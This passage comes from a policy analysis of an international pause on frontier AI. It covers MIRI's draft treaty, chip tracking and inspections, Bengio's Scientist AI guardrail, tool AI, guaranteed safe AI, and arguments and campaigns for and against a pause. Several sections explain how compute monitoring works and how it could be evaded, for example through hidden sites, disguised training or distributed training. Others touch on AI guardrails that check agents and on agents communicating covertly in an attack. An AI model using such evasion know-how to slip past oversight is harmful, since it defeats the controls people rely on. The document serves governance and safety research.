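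*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the most detailed plan, a full treaty of 15 articles drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades, while people kept using existing models. Scher and colleagues think it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but they concede that the political will didn't exist.

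### The draft agreement

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, with a technical body under it to run the controls. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. The authors think the two powers could bring in nearly everyone. If they didn't, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

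The limits on training would depend on the size of the run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a new model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody could give further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Between 10²² FLOP and those limits, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and it could use only techniques on an approved list.
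- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could do as they liked.

These limits are strict. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need 36 times the maximum, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much as the limit allows. The proposal sets the maximum low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep making small runs more powerful. It describes its figures as best guesses.

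Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site that inspectors could monitor. Owners could still use them remotely for permitted work. A group just under the limit could train small models in private, since 16 H100s running efficiently take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, but it would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a forbidden model.

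Countries would have 120 days to move all such clusters to declared sites. The paper's own timetable is slower. Governments would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 by day 100, but they would have until the second year to monitor the smallest ones. Some countries would therefore probably miss the treaty's deadline even if they tried to meet it.

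### Inspections and violations

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Until it did, other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, although no member has used it yet. An AI treaty would probably need a similar rule, at least for the two countries with the most chips.

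The draft relies heavily on what the two governments could do alone. Each would run its own verification with satellites and spies, and would receive everything the technical body learned. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". These include seizing chips, bombing a data centre and sabotaging the project by hacking. Except in emergencies, the member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

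Scher and colleagues spell this threat out because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands it. The precedents they cite include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb a data centre in either country would be harder to believe and far more dangerous to carry out. This part of the treaty would therefore be weakest between its two most important members.

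### Tracking, finding and checking chips

*How to Catch a GPU*, the comparison of eight proposed agreements, divides enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must keep new chips away from unmonitored buyers, find chips already outside the system, and make sure monitored chips do only permitted work. Some of the tools for these tasks are much more developed than others.

| Task | Available now | In development | Missing |
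|---|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Export controls; sales records | Location checks | A record of every chip from factory to data centre |
| Find hidden chips | Satellite images; electricity records; informants | Better combinations of these methods | A reliable way to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Check monitored chips | On-site inspectors; cameras; power meters; billing records | Software that recognises training; identity checks on cloud customers | Tamper-resistant counters in chips; cryptographic proof of what a chip computed |

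New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. These controls would work even if dangerous models came to need very few chips, although stealing enough of them would then be easier. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already accepts them at its nuclear facilities.

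Finding existing chips is much harder. According to Epoch AI figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are known, but Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

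But a government could also hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors couldn't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even 10,000 could train the 400-billion-parameter model in under three months. The 16-chip rule is therefore far stricter than anything inspectors could enforce against a determined government. Inspectors would depend on insiders to report hidden sites, and the draft treaty would offer those people and their families asylum.

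Once inspectors know where chips are, they can limit or detect training from outside the chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than serving customers does, so inspectors could fit network connections that are fast enough for serving customers but too slow for training. Software can also recognise training from patterns in power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms, reports that this software is 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises training.

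The tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. An H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults and aren't secured against the chip's owner. One proposal would put 10,000 tiny security circuits in each chip, which would stop working once they had used up an authorised allowance of computing. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. An estimate in the same survey is that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If development began in January 2027, inspectors would have to wait until at least mid-2032 for the chips to be in wide use.

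The survey argues that such devices needn't be impossible to break, as long as inspectors could see that someone had tampered with them. Until the devices exist, inspectors could switch off any chips they couldn't check and make sure they stayed off. This is reliable but would end the ordinary use of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve.

### Checking what researchers do

A limit on chips would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing. These gains can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research that improves AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

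Chip inspections would miss much of the forbidden research. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half the amount the treaty would leave unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

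Inspectors would also have to monitor people. The top AI companies may have about 5,000 researchers, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for everyone who matters to frontier development. His catalogue lists 28 measures, some not ready to use. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and have AI systems search company code for new training methods. They could also test permitted models for unexplained improvements, which might reveal that someone had used forbidden techniques. Rewards could encourage people to report violations. One US programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

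Most researchers would probably obey a ban anyway. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. But the ban would also forbid people to teach or publish prohibited research, which in the United States would raise the free speech problems that a limit on training might avoid. It would also give governments new reasons to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

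These checks work best while people do the research. Inspectors can notice when a well-known scientist leaves her job, but they would see no such departure if a secret programme used AI researchers, which their owner can copy as often as the available computing allows. The programme would also need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might report it. At a declared company, automation would help inspectors, because they could record everything an AI system did with fewer objections about privacy, but this wouldn't help them at a site they hadn't found.

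The draft treaty allows existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that they could speed up AI research much. That assumption is less safe now if Amodei is right that AI is speeding up its own development. A pause that began today might require monitoring what people ask existing models to do, and the authors don't know how hard that would be.

### Why the START inspections were easier

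Rival governments have opened secret sites to each other before. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged the locations and layouts of their sites, shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and used satellites to check each other's claims. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

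Scher and colleagues borrow several of these methods. For instance, START kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make the missiles easier to monitor, and their proposed AI treaty would try to keep AI chips away from other computers for the same reason.

The comparison fails in several ways. A nuclear missile is large, belongs to a government and has one purpose. An AI chip usually belongs to a company and can both answer customers' questions and train new models, so counting chips isn't enough. START also left each country with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance, whereas a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of an AI pause.

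Time is another difference. START took nine years to negotiate, with interruptions, and another three to come into force. If the computing needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 5 × 10²¹, which is below the level the draft treaty would monitor.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

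Barnett, who also helped to write the draft treaty, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He grades the ways this could happen by how easily a government could recover:

- Some losses are reversible. Countries might refuse inspections, companies might gain political influence, or an owner might learn to fool the monitoring equipment. Governments could recover through diplomacy, new laws or better equipment.
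- Others would be difficult to reverse. Chips might spread to owners whom nobody tracks, more countries might build advanced chip factories, or the public might come to depend on AI.
- A few would be almost impossible to reverse, such as the spread of a more efficient algorithm or the release of a dangerous model.

Governments that expected a pause might stockpile chips in secret, which could make the chips harder to track. Armed forces may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and then even a government that was complying with the pause would struggle to prove it.

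Distributed training is another difficult case because it splits a training run among many small clusters that exchange data over ordinary networks. A thousand clusters of 15 H100s would each fall below the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, but together would have as much computing power as a large data centre. Governments could cap the memory in unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. They could also lower the chip limit, but inspectors would then have many more small owners to check.

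The worst problem would be a dangerous model that had already been trained, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Training one may take thousands of chips, but running a copy could take only a few, so governments would have to control very small clusters too.

Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, including any that could substantially help develop a more harmful one. Some current models may already qualify, in which case governments have lost part of their control. It would still be worthwhile to track chips, because that would make larger training runs easier to stop.

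The preparations Barnett asks for, such as tracking chips and funding hardware monitoring, would cost little. Scher and colleagues would add an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing, which the two governments have already discussed, and trial inspections using satellite images and public records. They also want countries to share the locations of large data centres and not to build secret ones. A government that never wanted a pause could still use most of this because, as Barnett points out, steering AI development would require largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

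### What would end the pause, and who would decide

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines START and seven other arms-control and environmental agreements. None of them set specific criteria for when the agreement would end, and they mainly explained how a country could leave. An AI pause has a greater need for a planned end, because countries would give up useful technology for as long as it lasted.

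Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully. The Executive Council would have to raise the limits by consensus, so either the United States or China could prolong the pause by withholding agreement.

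A fixed end date would be simpler than a decision by experts, because everyone can tell when a date has arrived. But AI might not be any safer by then, and companies that expected the pause to end could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments would first have to agree on what to ask it, such as the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. A government that cared more about unemployment or its military position could reject the answer, and companies would try to meet the wording of any test rather than its purpose.

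Finke recommends a pause for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal resembles the Sanders–Casar bill, except that the fixed period would give the organisation a deadline. Governments would still have to decide what to do if the organisation produced no usable conditions in time.

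Withdrawal rules would affect how long any pause lasted. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Without such a rule, a country could build up its chip industry under the treaty and then leave to race. But a strict rule might discourage countries from joining, and it might not stop a determined government from leaving. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a weapon despite the consequences.

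### Would progress jump afterwards?

Critics worry that a pause would create an overhang, meaning a stock of unused chips and ideas that companies would exploit all at once when the pause ended. Suppose a pause stopped training for two years but nothing else. If the computing available for the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year, the first new run could be 25 times as large as the last one before the pause. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, each operation would achieve nine times as much. Together, these gains would equal a 225-fold increase in computing. For a six-month pause, the same calculation gives about a 4-fold increase.

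The result could be a much more capable model, and nobody would have had any experience with the models in between. Safety researchers learn a lot from studying each new model, so a sudden jump could waste part of the time the pause had gained.

A jump that large is unlikely, though, because investors would probably buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train with them, and researchers would progress more slowly without large experiments. A treaty could reduce the jump further. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict that research and let the Executive Council cap chip production. Even after the full jump, AI would only reach the level it would have reached without a pause, and society would have had two more years to prepare.

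Governments could also let development restart slowly. Finke imagines raising the limit on training computation in steps. If governments tripled it every six months, companies would need about 18 months to use a 25-fold increase in computing. This wouldn't slow the use of stored ideas, since a more efficient algorithm helps at any size of run. Inspectors could control those ideas by gradually adding new techniques to the draft treaty's approved list. But they would have to keep monitoring chips and training runs well after the pause officially ended, when companies would most want the monitoring to stop.

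## Supporting safer ways of building AI instead of, or alongside, a pause

If companies built AI the same way after a pause as before it, the pause would mostly have postponed the danger. Many people therefore want to change what companies build. Some see safer designs as a reason not to pause, while others would use a pause to develop them.

### Differential development and defensive acceleration

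The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on risks to human survival. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and slow down dangerous ones. In biology, that means getting vaccines and sensors before anyone develops new biological weapons.

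Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. This means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without putting a central authority in charge. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

Someone can accept either of these ideas and still support a pause, though people often present them as alternatives to slowing AI down. Slowing dangerous technologies is half of Bostrom's definition. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin wrote that if liability rules proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

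### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build powerful AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger comes from agency, an AI system's ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. Current training encourages agency by teaching models to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive each other, and then using reinforcement learning to reward the models for getting results.

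The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Its suggested uses are helping human scientists, checking what AI agents propose to do, and helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

1. Software labels the training data by source. If a website claims that a drug is safe, the system records that the website made the claim, not that the drug is safe. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs go in as facts.
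2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the data. It can work through intermediate hypotheses that another component suggests, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a theorem is true.
3. A guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it holds back. It blocks the action if the difference is too large.

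*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious failure without the patch and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. Installing the patch would multiply the odds of failure by about ten, so a guardrail that allowed at most a fivefold increase would block the installation.

The most important rule is that nobody may reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, can frighten customers into withdrawing their money. If developers kept whichever version of a forecasting model was right most often, they might end up with one that caused bank runs. Bengio's group would train the Predictor only on a fixed dataset. Later events could become data for a future model, but they couldn't affect the training of the current one.

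### What the safety argument covers

The 2026 paper gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of 100 million, the limit would be 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. These numbers are illustrative, because no one has measured C or R for a real system.

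Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan had to pass 20 safety checks, and a flawed Predictor had a 10% chance of wrongly approving it at each one. If the errors were independent, the plan would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a single blind spot could make the Predictor wrong on all 20 checks. The paper leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing, and it doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

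It also leaves out deliberate misuse and agents that developers build around the Predictor. These gaps are large because someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and says preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards. The researchers also can't rule out that the network holds beliefs it can't put into words, though they think such a network would have trouble hiding a sustained plan.

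### Can Scientist AI keep up?

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. It began with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and enough money for about 18 months. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources.

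The largest commitment came on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

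C$300 million, or roughly US$220 million, is a lot for a non-profit but not much for a frontier developer. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, it would buy about 7,000 chips, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on those chips would take about four months, and a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly two years.

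Bengio thinks a guardrail AI must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, so scale matters. He planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. Starting from open models should help, since the best have recently been only about four months behind the frontier. Running the guardrail could also be expensive, since OpenAI's own monitoring in 2026 used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

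LawZero's main published result so far is theoretical. The 2026 paper sets out what the labelling software must do but gives no finished algorithm. Whether the Predictor could match ordinary models depends on separate assumptions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that accuracy and safety don't conflict in this design. Even if so, a system that is accurate for its size could still be weaker than its rivals. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which is enthusiastic about the project.

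### Keeping AI as a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a less technical route in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties in one system: high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks developers could safely build powerful AI that lacked at least one of them. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is excellent at its task and helped win a Nobel Prize in 2024, but it can't do much else and doesn't act on its own.

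Aguirre would use law to keep companies from combining all three properties. He suggests capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is five times the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run used as an example earlier, so it would allow some very capable models. Companies that built systems with all three properties would also face much stricter liability than those that built tools.

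Tools already have a market, so this approach needs less research funding than Scientist AI. Its main weakness is that customers often prefer agents. A programmer would rather have AI fix a bug than suggest how to fix it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win commercially and would also learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run and which information to look for.

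Someone could turn a tool into an agent, as with Scientist AI. A narrow tool can also be dangerous in its own field, as the argument over the biology model ESM3 shows. A tool rule would therefore need some of the same capability tests and inspections as a pause.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes a way to prove that an AI system will meet a safety requirement. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

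For an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows through the lines, and the specification might forbid overloading any of them. A powerful AI could design a control program and write a proof that the program never breaks this rule. The grid operator wouldn't need to trust or even understand the AI, because a much simpler program could check the proof.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The verifier is the approach's most mature part. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its AI had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with computer-checked proofs. This is encouraging because writing proofs by hand is slow. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, did what its designers specified took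 roughly 20 person-years.

The other two parts are much harder. A proof holds only if the world model is right, so a proof that the agents in the Hugging Face attack couldn't communicate would have been worthless if the model had left out the internal system they used as a message board. Specifying harm is also difficult outside engineering. Engineers can define an overloaded line precisely, but nobody has a mathematical definition of manipulating a voter or helping someone make a weapon.

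Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for software and machines that people already understand well. It might help restrain frontier models indirectly, for example by proving that the software isolating an agent has no gaps of a certain kind. It is much less likely to prove that a general-purpose chatbot is safe.

### What governments could do to favour safer designs

Research grants, such as those that fund LawZero, can pay for work that companies neglect because it won't produce a product soon. They can also sustain research on an approach until companies need it, but they don't slow a company that ignores the results.

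Public computing can help researchers who couldn't otherwise test their ideas at scale. Canada plans to spend up to C$890 million over seven years on a public AI supercomputer, which for-profit companies can use only as partners in a consortium, according to Torys (2026). But a country that wants safer AI needs to reserve time on its machines for work on safety. Some public spending on computing makes AI more widely available without making it safer. In May, for example, the Government of Canada (2026) awarded C$66 million from a separate C$300 million computing fund to 44 projects aimed at helping ordinary businesses use AI.

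Governments could also use their purchasing power by refusing to buy AI agents unless an independent guardrail checks their actions, which would give LawZero or its competitors a first market. Such a rule would probably affect products more than research, since a government contract doesn't normally control what a company does with unreleased models. Officials may also want weaker safeguards, as when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions.

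Prizes work best when judges can easily recognise success. In a contest that ended in 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA paid the winner $4 million for an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. This is close to what Buterin means by defensive acceleration. A similar prize could reward a working prototype of the tamper-resistant chip counters that an international pause would need. Prizes are less suitable for alignment, because there is no agreed test for a solution.

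Liability is the only one of these measures that makes dangerous designs more expensive. If companies had to pay for harm caused by autonomous general-purpose agents even when they had been careful, some would build AI tools instead. But no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its own value, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents to reflect the larger disaster the company had risked. If a minor break-in revealed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the company would owe an additional $100 million. Courts would need a credible estimate of that chance, though, and experts differ widely on such risks.

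### Leicht's case against a pause

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause. Writing a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data centre moratorium in March 2026, he says AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In his view, better algorithms need large amounts of hardware to be useful, so governments have only a few big companies to watch; several private companies compete for customers and staff, which limits the power of each; and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that a halt would scatter the money, chips and researchers, and that the industry would then rebuild somewhere less favourable.

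Leicht thinks a domestic halt without an international treaty is likely, because the treaty is the hardest part of a pause. Politicians who had the votes for a domestic halt before an election would pass it rather than wait years for a treaty, and any country that stayed out could then attract the industry. He thinks this partial pause would be worse than none, even though partial measures still bring some progress in most areas of policy.

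Leicht argues that support for a pause comes mainly from the left and right edges of the two parties. Ideas that Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley share, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law. A radical demand can sometimes make a moderate one look reasonable, but he saw no moderates asking for a milder pause. Moderate Democrats attacked the moratorium within hours, and Leicht expects others to condemn it because doing so is an easy way to show they aren't against technology.

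He would have governments first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, then build up a closely supervised market for independent assessments of AI companies. Finally, they would write narrow rules to fix any problems the assessors found.

The warning about a badly designed domestic pause is the strongest part of this argument. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin without an agreement with China, and Gan's model shows how quickly a rival could erase an American lead. But Leicht's claim that no moderates want a milder brake now looks out of date. Since he wrote, members of both parties have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop a dangerous model without pausing the whole industry. That power could be one of the narrow rules in his third step.

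His plan also needs time, which he estimates at "months to years". If companies develop the automated coder in 2027, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median estimates, the assessors might still be learning their job when the most dangerous period begins.

### The benefits that a pause would delay

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He considers these benefits already tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, so he thinks safety research should continue alongside development.

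Castro gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would lead to about 3 million more deaths. That is about 0.04% of the people alive, so the pause would save more lives on average than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. A ten-year pause would need to reduce it by about 0.4 points.

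The economic cost would also outlast the pause. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 1% smaller in later years than it would otherwise have been.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, would reject the risk side of this calculation. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he calls it "extremely misleading" to present figures for the risk of extinction to the public, because they are guesses that look like measurements. That is a fair criticism of any precise figure, but someone who opposes a one-year pause because of the lives that would be lost also has to guess that the pause would reduce the risk by less than a few hundredths of a percentage point.

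The 5% figure may also be too high for the first year, since new drugs still need clinical trials. Most versions of a pause would let people keep using existing models, so patients would lose only further improvements. Specialised medical tools could continue to improve if the law exempted them, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. Castro's objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the lost benefits would keep growing as long as the ban lasted.

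### What a pause would be for

Supporters of a pause can reply that safer designs need time, and that funding them doesn't slow other developers. Suppose LawZero trained its system with a tenth of the leading companies' computing. If both sides increased their computing fivefold each year, LawZero would never catch up. If the leaders stopped increasing theirs and LawZero kept growing at that rate, it would catch up in about 17 months. Even a guardrail as capable as the best agents would protect people only from the agents of companies that used it.

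But a pause on training could also stop the safer project, because a Scientist AI that matched today's best models would probably need far more training compute than the draft treaty allows. The treaty could exempt it, but someone could then turn the exempted model into an agent. Inspectors would therefore have to control who could run the model and what software surrounded it.

A pause without a plan would gain little, since companies would resume with methods that were no safer. The Sanders–Casar bill gives the government the task of writing rules, but researchers would also need a plan, with results they could check during the pause. For example, LawZero could test whether its guardrail catches agents that other researchers had deliberately trained to cause harm. If the guardrail kept failing, the government would know that the extra time wasn't helping and could fund other work.

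This is a reason to start the research before any pause, so that a country that can hold back for only a year doesn't spend the first six months hiring people and buying chips.

### Where the two approaches help or hinder each other

Some supporters of a pause also support safer ways of building AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, was one of LawZero's first donors. Bengio signed that letter, and his 2025 paper suggests that safer AI could make a global agreement easier to reach, because countries could accept strict limits on agents without giving up most of the benefits of AI. Liability rules, independent assessors and a register of chips would also be useful with or without a pause.

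Work on safer AI and campaigns for a pause compete for money less than they might seem to, at least for now. Nvidia has given computing to LawZero, but it sells AI chips and so has an obvious reason not to fund a campaign to stop training. Canada and Germany want AI industries of their own, and their ministers praised LawZero partly for strengthening "sovereign" AI. Private donors are more likely to have to choose between safer AI and a pause, because a few foundations and wealthy individuals fund much of the work on AI risk.

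Political attention is scarcer. Leicht worries that a fight over a pause will make lawmakers judge every AI safety bill by which side it seems to help. Funding research can also draw attention away from regulation, because it is easier than regulating companies and lets a government say it has acted. On the day he announced LawZero's funding, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". But CityNews reports that when asked whether AI threatens human existence, he didn't answer directly. He said Canada had already taken a lot of action, and pointed to the C$50 million it had given its AI Safety Institute.

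## Campaigns for a pause: demands, coalitions and protest

Campaigners hope public pressure will make governments do more than fund research. Several groups march together and use words such as "pause", "freeze" and "stop", but they make different demands of different people.

| Group | Demand | Who could grant it | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A worldwide halt to training more powerful models until they are safe | Governments, by treaty | An international agency decides which training runs go ahead |
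| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each company head to pause if the others credibly do | A few chief executives | All of them make the promise in public |
| Irreplaceable and its partners | A freeze on AI development until the public has a say | Congress | A federal law |
| Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Governments | A binding law or treaty |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with binding power over AI | The UK government and Parliament | The government carries out an assembly's decisions |
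| StopAI | An end to the AI industry | No single authority | The companies close |

PauseAI, which began in 2023, gives the most detail. Under its proposal (PauseAI, 2024), every UN member would sign a treaty creating an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. One test of "more powerful" is whether training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Smaller runs, perhaps from a billion parameters upwards, would also need the agency's approval. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone train a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens freely, since this takes only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. PauseAI's British branch now generally leaves such details to groups like MIRI, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post by the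 branch's organiser.

Stop the AI Race makes a much easier request. It asks chief executives to promise a pause on the condition that their rivals join, so they lose nothing until that happens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January about a collective pause, answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). But SFist points out that the condition covers Chinese companies, whose agreement it considers impossible to get. Even if every company promised, someone would still have to judge whether the others had "credibly" stopped. Amodei's recent statements that a pause is undesirable also make it less likely that every company will promise.

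In September the group turned to San Francisco's government instead. Its organiser, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wrote in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that he wanted the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. The city probably couldn't do much, because although many researchers work there, the companies can train models in data centres elsewhere.

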